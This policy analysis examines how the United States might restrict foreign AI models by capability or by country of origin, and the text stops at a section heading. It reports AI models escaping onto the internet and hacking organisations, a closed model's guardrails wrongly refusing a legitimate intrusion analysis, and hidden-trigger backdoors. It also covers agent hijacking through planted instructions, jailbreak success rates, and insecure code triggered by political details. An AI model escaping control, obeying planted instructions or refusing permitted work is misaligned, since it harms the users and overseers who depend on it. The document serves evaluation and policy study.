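# Restricting foreign AI models by capability: how import and market-access rules would be defined and enforced

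## What a capability-based restriction is and why it is being debated

A capability-based restriction on foreign AI models is a government rule that bars a foreign company's model from the country's market, or admits it only on conditions, because of what the model can do. One example would be a law barring American cloud companies from offering any foreign model that can break into computer networks without human help. The United States had no such law in early December 2026, but its officials and legislators had spent much of the year arguing over whether to restrict Chinese models, both for their capabilities and for several other reasons.

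### Imports and exports

A market-access restriction is any rule on what comes into a country that forbids people there to offer, host or use a product, or lets them do so only under certain conditions. For example, the US communications regulator banned imports of new models of Chinese drones in December 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

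An export control usually requires a company to get a licence before it sends goods, software or services abroad. The Commerce Department released one on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give more than a set amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China, Russia or some twenty other places. The rule may well delay Chinese models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters source who thinks it could push the Chinese developer Zhipu's next flagship model into 2027. But the rule doesn't stop Americans from using that model once Zhipu releases it.

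US officials have also aimed export controls at models themselves. A January 2025 rule covered the export of certain unpublished American models, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The department never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. In June 2026, the department's licence demand led the American developer Anthropic to disable two new models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

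The two kinds of rule are often confused in discussions of the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. The list is formally an export tool, because a company on it needs the department's approval to obtain US exports. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* describes that approval as likely to be denied. Yet Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes listing as a step that would in effect cut off US access to Chinese open models without a licence. That seems too strong, at least for models that anyone can download, because Zhipu was already on the list when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, described the company's newest model as publicly available. Listing does raise the legal risk of dealing with a developer. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese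 AI Models* warns American firms that they can breach export rules through the way they interact with a Chinese model.

### Terms

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download, alter and run it. A hosted model runs on someone else's computers, and people use it over the internet. A model can be both open-weight and hosted. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is far more than a personal computer can hold in memory, so most people who use K3 will use a hosted copy even though the weights are free.

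Who hosts a model also matters. Airbnb uses a few Chinese models and told Reuters that they run only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* includes that statement and a reply from John Moolenaar, chair of the House's China committee, that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

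A derivative model is made by further training, merging or compressing another model. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Composer 2, a model from the American coding tool Cursor, is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Derivatives are common, and roughly 40% of new ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are based on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, according to National Law Review.

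Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers legitimately distill their own models, and other developers' models with permission. American developers and US agencies say Chinese companies have done it without permission and on an industrial scale. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

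Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. A model trained with 10^26 operations took ten times as many as one trained with 10^25. Most of these operations occur in pretraining, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation helps mainly in post-training, the later stage that refines how the model performs particular tasks. If Chan is right, a developer can use distillation to make a model noticeably better without adding much to its training compute, and a rule that counts only operations would miss the improvement.

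A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. Benchmark results help people estimate how far a model is behind the frontier, which here means the most capable models released at a given time. These estimates vary with the model and the tester. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, it judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months old. K3 topped a major coding leaderboard that same month, ahead of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to National Law Review.

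### Country, conduct or capability

A government can rest a restriction on where the developer is based, on what the developer did, or on what the model can do.

The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of October 2026, would restrict AI models by the developer's country. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes it as barring federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. A model's test results would make no difference. Under another bill, summarised by PYMNTS, a product could be removed from a federal blacklist if there were credible evidence that no foreign adversary controls or influences it.

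H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is a proposed restriction based on conduct. According to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, the Secretary of State would identify foreign entities that are extracting the abilities of closed American models. Offenders would go on a public list and become eligible for the Entity List and for sanctions. The bill excludes authorised distillation, which its sponsors call a legitimate research method.

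Fewer proposals would restrict foreign models based on capability than on other grounds. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes requiring cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to confirm that a foreign open model has passed safety tests before they host it.

Each type of rule would apply differently to Kimi K3. A rule about Chinese developers would cover it from the day of release. A rule about conduct would cover it only if investigators could show that Moonshot used unauthorised distillation, which the company disputes. Under a capability rule, coverage would depend on K3's test results, and a French or Korean model with the same results would be treated the same way.

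### What a capability-based rule must specify

Somebody drafting such a rule has five things to settle:

1. The trigger, which is the measurable property that brings a model under the rule, together with its threshold, the value at which the rule begins to apply. The property might be training compute, a benchmark score or a demonstrated ability such as writing working cyberattacks.
2. The tester. This could be the developer, a government office such as CAISI or a private auditor. When K3 came out, many of the performance claims in circulation were Moonshot's own.
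3. The forbidden act, and who is bound. Downloading weights, hosting a model for customers, selling a product built on it and using it inside a government agency are separate acts by separate people. The rule also has to say whether derivative models count.
4. The revision schedule. If Chinese open-weight models really do trail the frontier by six to eight months, a line drawn at today's best performance will have open-weight models on the wrong side of it within a year.
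5. The notice, meaning the time people get between learning of a rule and having to obey it.

No US rule on models yet defines all five by capability, but two federal measures from 2026 show how the choices can be written.

The November chip rule applies above 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing power that anyone can calculate from the chips' specifications. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Much of the checking falls to private companies, since chip exporters and data centres must find out who ultimately owns their customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after its release, though some data centres already serving customers the rule covers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. An equally clear threshold for what a model can do would be much harder to write, because no specification sheet lists a model's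 abilities.

The other measure is a Department of Homeland Security order that names DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, and sets no capability threshold. Civilian federal agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have, except on their national security systems. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that they must also remove other vendors' tools built using DeepSeek. The department's reasons concern possible malware and data reaching China, and have little to do with how capable the models are. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) adds that the secretary must review the order every year and that agencies had 60 days from its issue to ask for exceptions. The order is dated 24 July, but the department published it on 19 October. Counted from 24 July, the window for exceptions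 closed almost four weeks before outside vendors could have read the order.

### How the US debate arose

The debate predates Kimi K3. Commerce Department officials drafted rules against Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them, according to Axios reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. In April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property. That same month, the two House committees opened their investigation into American firms that use Chinese models.

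There were many such firms because the models were cheap and good enough. By mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch among many models. That figure probably overstates their share of the whole market because it excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. MacCarthy cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter.

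Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July, at first only as a hosted service. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest open-weight model to that date, and Geo News' *China's Kimi K3 goes open-source, breaks new ground with Fable-tier results* (2026) reported the company's claim that K3 was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. By then, WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) notes, the announcement had already set off a sell-off in AI shares. The delay matters for anyone designing a restriction, because blocking Moonshot's service would have mostly kept K3 from American users only until the weights were released. After that, there were copies that neither Moonshot nor any government could recall.

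Reports that officials were weighing restrictions came out the same month. The options, some of them dating from 2025, included:

- an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches,
- Entity List designations,
- supply-chain restrictions, and
- an official advisory discouraging use.

According to The Decoder, K3 and a change of personnel in the White House restored the influence of those who support tighter rules. It relies on unnamed sources for this and for the prediction that there would be no formal ban, only something "slower and more durable" made up of procurement rules, sanctions threats and public pressure. Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction companies guilty of distilling American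 models, and on 29 July Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for broader limits on government contractors' use of Chinese models, as IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* reports. The White House also settled on a framework for reviewing new models before release, which is voluntary and excludes open models.

Capability became more central to the debate in September, when an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The House committees emphasised this in their report of 20 November, but their remedies are based on country of origin. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that their twelve recommendations include banning Chinese-developed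 models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It also notes that the committees did not establish that any of the companies they examined had suffered a cyberattack or a leak through its use of Chinese models.

Congress was considering other measures by then. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would have the Defense Department stop using models from ten named Chinese companies and, in Zhou's summary, any model "substantially derived" from theirs, including by distillation. Read literally, that could cover an American model trained from scratch on a Chinese model's outputs. The BLADE Act, a Senate bill described in Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), would have the executive branch identify the foreign entities behind illicit distillation. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source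 AI race* (2026) describes a milder bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

None of this amounts to a general ban. On 18 November Reuters reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but that officials had so far not restricted or punished the Chinese developers. Part of the reason may be legal. Chan, quoted by Outlook India, thinks an outright ban on freely downloadable models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech.

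The measures taken over the next two weeks concerned chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary to the Entity List, along with Megaspeed, a data-centre company under investigation over chips diverted to China. Alibaba calls its subsidiary's listing an error. The listing does not stop Americans from using Alibaba's Qwen models. On 1 December the department issued guidance on the chip rule.

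Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were trying to attach several chip-export bills and the BLADE Act to the year-end defence bill. Any bill not passed by January, when Democrats take over both houses, lapses and has to start again.

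## The view that any model should be admitted if it passes a common test

Supporters of a common test argue that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* points to two incidents from the summer of 2026. Both involved American developers, so a rule against Chinese models would not have prevented them. A model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reported that its own models had got onto the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations. Neither company noticed until days or weeks later.

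It might also have made the first one harder to deal with. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's guardrails wrongly blocked the request as a hacking attempt. Staff then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, and it worked. The episode shows that excluding a model because of its origin can harm security, though one case can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers.

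The other main argument is about fairness. If American models have to pass the same test, a foreign developer whose model fails can't easily call the result protectionism.

### From voluntary review to a condition of sale

The best-known plan comes from Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that the chief executive of Google DeepMind published in July 2026. Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. It would work like this:

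1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that reaches the threshold is "Frontier-class", and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. At this stage they do so voluntarily.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It also looks for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its guardrails.
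4. Once the assessment has proved "effective and robust", passing it becomes a condition of deploying any Frontier-class model in the US market.
5. After release, the labs work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

Models below the threshold are exempt. Hassabis says the rest "could" come under the framework, wherever they were made and whether they are open or closed. Most accounts of his proposal are less tentative. Covering all of these models would go well beyond the White House's voluntary framework. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he would include open models because, within 18 months, ones that no government controls could have today's cyber abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones.

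Under the proposal, a high benchmark score makes a model subject to the rule, and a safety assessment then decides whether the model is admitted. Hassabis doesn't specify the score or say what would count as failing the assessment. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes labs submitting models at least 30 days ahead, but Hassabis's essay says "up to" 30 days, which sets no minimum.

The definition of failure matters most for open-weight models. A closed model that can write working exploits might still pass, because its developer can block dangerous requests and watch for misuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, so a careful tester would want to know what it does without them. The same standard could then admit a closed model and bar an open one with identical abilities. That may well be the right result, but developers of open models would be unlikely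 to see it as equal treatment.

Just Security's version has no voluntary stage. A model would have to pass tests for cyber risk, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the market, and the government could withdraw it later if further testing found a flaw the first round had missed. Withdrawal makes sense for a hosted model, which the provider can switch off, but for downloaded weights it could only mean telling businesses to stop using their copies.

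The article gives two reasons to think this is practical. First, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3. This is decent evidence that Americans can test a Chinese model once it is released, but little evidence that they could get one a month earlier. Second, China itself requires developers, foreign and domestic, to submit models for screening before offering them to the public. That screening is largely about political content, so it is a precedent for making access conditional but not for the tests themselves.

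### Malicious users and the limits of a national test

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his position in a July 2026 post on the company's website after critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models. He says he has never advocated a ban, and he describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

The greater of the two fears in Amodei's post is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. American companies' use of Chinese models does not affect this risk, and the most dangerous model may be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. To address this risk, Amodei proposes chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation.

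The lesser fear is that someone misuses a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack, or that the model has serious alignment problems and pursues ends its developers didn't intend. Amodei thinks that open weights probably do raise this risk, since guardrails are hard to apply to them and nobody can recall them. But barring American businesses from using such models wouldn't help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and would download the weights anyway. Amodei instead proposes mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would use the results to judge how risky open models are.

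This argument is convincing about attackers but weaker about alignment. A model that misbehaves on its own can do damage inside a law-abiding company, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. Keeping it out of American businesses would protect them from that damage, even if criminals still used their own copies.

The argument also counts against the common test. If a foreign open-weight model fails and the United States bars it, the developer can still publish the weights, and malicious users can then get the model just as they could under a ban. An American test can affect those users only by changing what the developer does before release, for example if a company that wants American customers fixes the model or withholds the weights. Amodei more or less concedes this in the post, writing that testing would need to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would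 have to agree to it. Amodei thinks that may be possible, since China has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

There has been limited movement towards cooperation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, welcomes White House steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline involves much less cooperation than a shared test would. China has also called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Just Security suggests, as a compromise, a neutral technical agency whose assessments every government would accept.

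Just Security also doubts that Anthropic's position is as neutral as it sounds. The article interprets the company's stance on distillation as an indirect way to remove its main open-source competitors, using unproven allegations to achieve what a ban would. This interpretation goes further than the post, which asks for measures to deter distillation and says that a blanket ban on open-weight models would be the wrong remedy. Still, two of Amodei's three measures are directed at China, and a government could adopt those two without ever introducing the test.

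### Import bans as a way to enforce shared standards

The idea of using market access to enforce AI standards is older than the argument over Chinese models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries that had adopted minimum safety rules for advanced AI and could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

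Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency sets safety standards and audits governments on how well they oversee their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration does its own checks against the same standards, and it can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country falls short. Shipping has a similar system, in which ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that don't comply.

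Certifying countries gives different results from testing models. If China were certified, K3 could enter the United States on the basis of Chinese regulation; otherwise it would be shut out even if it were perfectly safe. The rule would therefore depend on how the country of origin regulates AI, not on whether that country is a rival, and any country could change its status by changing its laws.

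Trager and colleagues add an optional clause under which a country could keep its certificate only if its own laws banned AI products from uncertified countries. Governments usually prefer to leave the burden of punishing a rule-breaker to others. The clause is meant to counter this, because a government that failed to enforce the ban would put its own exports at risk. They acknowledge that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could unravel if one or two large markets left.

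The paper also considers whether import bans would be legal under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), assuming that those rules cover AI, which it calls debatable. Countries may restrict trade to protect life and health if the restriction isn't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To decide whether a measure is necessary, a WTO panel considers:

- how important the protected interest is,
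- how much the measure contributes to protecting it,
- how far it restricts trade, and
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues expect the bans they propose to pass if the bans reduce the risks effectively, partly because they would enforce internationally agreed standards. A test designed by the United States alone would lack that support. China could also use Amodei's point to argue that keeping a downloadable model out of American offices does little to stop attacks. The United States might then rely on the separate exception for essential security interests, which leaves more to a government's own judgement.

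Google's June white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), takes up a milder form of mutual recognition. It proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, that would verify developers' safety practices before they launch frontier models "on the U.S. market". That wording seems to cover foreign developers launching in the United States, and the paper's proposals for frontier models contain no separate rule for foreign ones. Until there is a capability standard, the threshold would be 10^26 operations of training compute.

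Google hopes that other governments will sign reciprocity agreements, so that models verified by the FARO automatically count as verified in their countries. Reciprocity would normally mean that the United States also accepts other countries' approvals, but Google doesn't say whether a model approved in France or China could skip the American check. If it could, the United States would need to trust the foreign regulator, which is the problem that Trager and colleagues' international audits would address. At first, mutual recognition would cover only paperwork, because the FARO wouldn't judge the models themselves. Developers would publish their own safety frameworks, attest that they had followed them and undergo yearly audits of their procedures.

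Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed something closer to the 2023 plan. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wants a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies and give those that comply access to markets and frontier models.

### Whether the bills in Congress reach foreign models

In September 2026, senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters obtained from people close to the talks. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, and a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. *US senators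 weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

It isn't clear whether any of this would have applied to foreign models. The senators had published no text, and the press accounts name only American companies. The answer would probably have depended on the specific power. A duty on developers is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the United States, but a power to block a release could still work if it covered the American companies that host the foreign model.

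The talks had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that there would be no committee action before the November election. Other bills have since moved ahead of the draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones by 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model is released.

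The House's FRONTIER Act, as first introduced in July, has the same difficulty with foreign developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. This power would be much weaker over a laboratory in Beijing than over one in San Francisco.

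### Whether a costly test would favour incumbents

Critics suspect that the largest American developers favor a test because they would pass it most easily. *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process demands, while startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst quoted by Kahn, called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap".

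Hassabis's proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that expulsion from FINRA can amount to exclusion from the securities business, and that an AI body could have similar power over whether a company may sell its product. FINRA also has more than 3,200 member firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, whereas an AI body might start with a handful. If a few competitors fund the body that sets the threshold, they could easily end up with a threshold that suits them.

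Hassabis's main reply is the exemption for weaker models, which would spare most startups and academics. It works for a small company that trains a small model, but it depends on the model's scores rather than the company's size, and Hassabis doesn't mention derivative models. A five-person startup that gives K3 some further training might well have to submit a Frontier-class model. Hassabis also wants a board with an independent majority and seats for open-source representatives. In time, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from the labs. These safeguards would help if they survived the negotiations over who pays.

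The objection is weaker against a test run by a publicly funded public body, because incumbents would have less influence over the threshold. A ban by country would protect incumbents even more than a test would, because it would exclude their cheapest competitors regardless of what their models could do, whereas K3 could at least pass a test.

### Developers with no American business to lose

The one firm reason Hassabis gives foreign developers to submit their models is access to American customers. ITPro questions why Chinese companies in particular would heed an American standards body. A company that doesn't sell in the United States loses nothing by ignoring it, and any open-weight models it releases can still reach American users.

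Hassabis told Axios that labs would want to earn the "frontier" label because it would carry prestige. That might appeal to a young company looking for customers abroad, but it seems a weak reason to hand an unreleased model to a rival government. Kahn's argument is stronger. Many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration, and if AI regulators came to do the same, a developer that failed the American test would lose far more than its American sales. Trager and colleagues' import ban would add pressure, because it covers products made with a model as well as the model itself. A Chinese manufacturer that exports to the United States would then want its government to meet the standard, even if the company that supplied its AI had no foreign customers. However, customs officials would need some way to find out which AI was used to make which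 goods.

None of these incentives applies to a model that a government builds for its own military or intelligence services. Kahn raises this objection to the FINRA plan, and Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI. Amodei relies on chip controls for military and intelligence models.

The effect of a compulsory test on commercial models depends largely on who may submit them. Under Hassabis's proposal, labs submit their own. If nobody else may do so, the test would bar every Frontier-class foreign model whose developer didn't submit it, including those that would have passed, much like the bans that Amodei and Just Security oppose. A rule could avoid this by letting others submit models. An American cloud company that wants to sell access to K3 has a good reason to submit the published weights, even if Moonshot has none.

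## The view that models should be restricted by country of origin, with tests as evidence

People who want to restrict models by origin object to using the same test for every model because it measures how a model behaves when tested, while much of their worry is about the company that made it. They don't usually deny that American models can be dangerous. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August 2026, is the fullest statement of the case for restricting by origin. Written by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, it calls for the government to test Chinese models, publish the results and use them to decide what to restrict.

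### Why the developer's country might matter

Moonshot and Zhipu have to obey Chinese law. A model could pass every test in March and be replaced in September by one that the developer altered at a ministry's request. American developers also answer to a government, but Washington does not see its own influence over them as a threat.

If someone has trained a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase, a tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably miss this backdoor. Open weights help less than open source code would, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads a program. The Just Security article lists backdoors among the things that testers can measure, which seems too optimistic, because a test can show that a backdoor exists but not that there is none. This limit strengthens the case for an origin rule, since there would be much less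 reason to care who built a model if tests could rule out backdoors.

The third worry is dependence. Replacing a model is slow and expensive once a company has built its products around it, and Just Security adds that cheap Chinese models are displacing the American open-source developers who might have supplied a replacement. Moonshot also keeps some influence through K3's licence. Any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, and its customers might never see the terms. Still, dependence on downloaded weights is milder than dependence on a hosted service, because Moonshot can't switch off a copy on an American server. It could, however, stop publishing new models and leave users with an ageing one.

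Even so, the article doesn't support an immediate ban, because a ban couldn't recall copies that people already have and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It recommends that CAISI test new Chinese models within days, preferably with allied governments. The author recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would then work with American developers on standards for a trustworthy model, including standards on political bias and resistance to attack.

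NIST can't make its standards binding, but other bodies can. For example, NIST SP 800-171 began as guidance on protecting sensitive government information and is now a condition of defence contracts. Just Security expects cloud companies and large customers to adopt standards for AI models first, followed by federal buyers.

Up to this point the plan resembles a common test, and the article says that any model meeting the standards, American or foreign, would count as safe. But the legal power it recommends for restricting models covers only companies linked to foreign adversaries, so an American model that failed the same test would stay on the market.

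### Agent hijacking and safeguards

By August 2026, CAISI had published five evaluations of Chinese models. Two measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task, such as an email or website. CAISI says a hijacked agent might, for example, steal the user's data or run malware.

DeepSeek's models had the worst results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated workplace, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

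CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so this finding applies directly to a company that hosts its own copy. Hosting the model on an American server doesn't protect against attacks that arrive by email. But any criminal could exploit the weakness, and its existence isn't evidence that DeepSeek or the Chinese government put it there.

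Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reports that testers chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of malicious task and route of entry, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also appeared to withstand more of the new attacks found by an automated system than the other open-weight models did, though fewer than the closed American ones. That automated search covered only one task and one route, so it is weak evidence. Even so, susceptibility to hijacking seems to vary a lot between Chinese developers, and a rule that treated it as a national trait would be wrong about GLM-5.2. Just Security's claim that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a standard also seems too strong given these results.

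Chinese models did worse overall in tests of safeguards, which are a model's refusals and any filters around it. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. However, it never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks that weren't openly malicious, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

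These figures are a poor measure of what an attacker can do with a local copy, because the attacker can remove its safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its results, which come from prompting alone, as a minimum. The same caution applies to American open-weight models.

In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI left the closed American models' extra filters on and gave the Chinese models none. This was reasonable because it matched what the public gets from the American services and what someone would get by installing GLM-5.2 without additions. But an American cloud company could put its own filters around GLM-5.2, and the tests don't show how safe that service would be.

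### Political content and insecure code

CAISI also checked how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones. According to iHLS, the test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. In a later evaluation with more questions, CAISI found that the answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

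Running the model locally doesn't remove this bias, because training built it into the weights. How much it matters depends on the use. A slanted account of the Tiananmen Square massacre is a serious defect in a search engine or a school tutor, but mostly irrelevant in a tool that converts spreadsheets.

Just Security says CAISI has found the bias deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. The K2 Thinking results don't fit that claim well, because the model was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, which was several months older, and less censored in English. CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 didn't cover political content, so they don't show whether the newest models are worse.

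CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) connects political details in prompts with the security of the code a model writes. The cybersecurity company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, each with 121 variations in the instructions. One variation might tell the model that it was writing code for a financial institution, and another might add that the institution was based in Taiwan. None of these details were relevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested, and had another language model grade the code for vulnerabilities.

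With no added details in the instructions, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

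CrowdStrike used the raw weights with no outside filters, so the problem exists in a local copy. The size of the problem is less clear. Each variation produced only 250 answers, and the biggest increase among the 121 variations is probably partly due to luck. The grader was also imperfect, agreeing with a human about which code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85 answers. The study covers a model from January 2025, so it can't show that K3 has the same flaw.

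The study also doesn't show sabotage. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. If so, the study is still decent support for the worry about hidden flaws, because this flaw arose without anyone planning it and an ordinary coding benchmark wouldn't have found it.

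CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Meta's American open-weight model, Llama, on R1's answers. This suggests that distillation can carry a flaw into a model with an American base, which gives some support to rules that cover derivatives, such as the clause on "substantially derived" models in the Senate's defence bill. But not every model trained on Chinese outputs will inherit the flaw, and testing could identify those that do.

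### The ICTS programme and its two precedents

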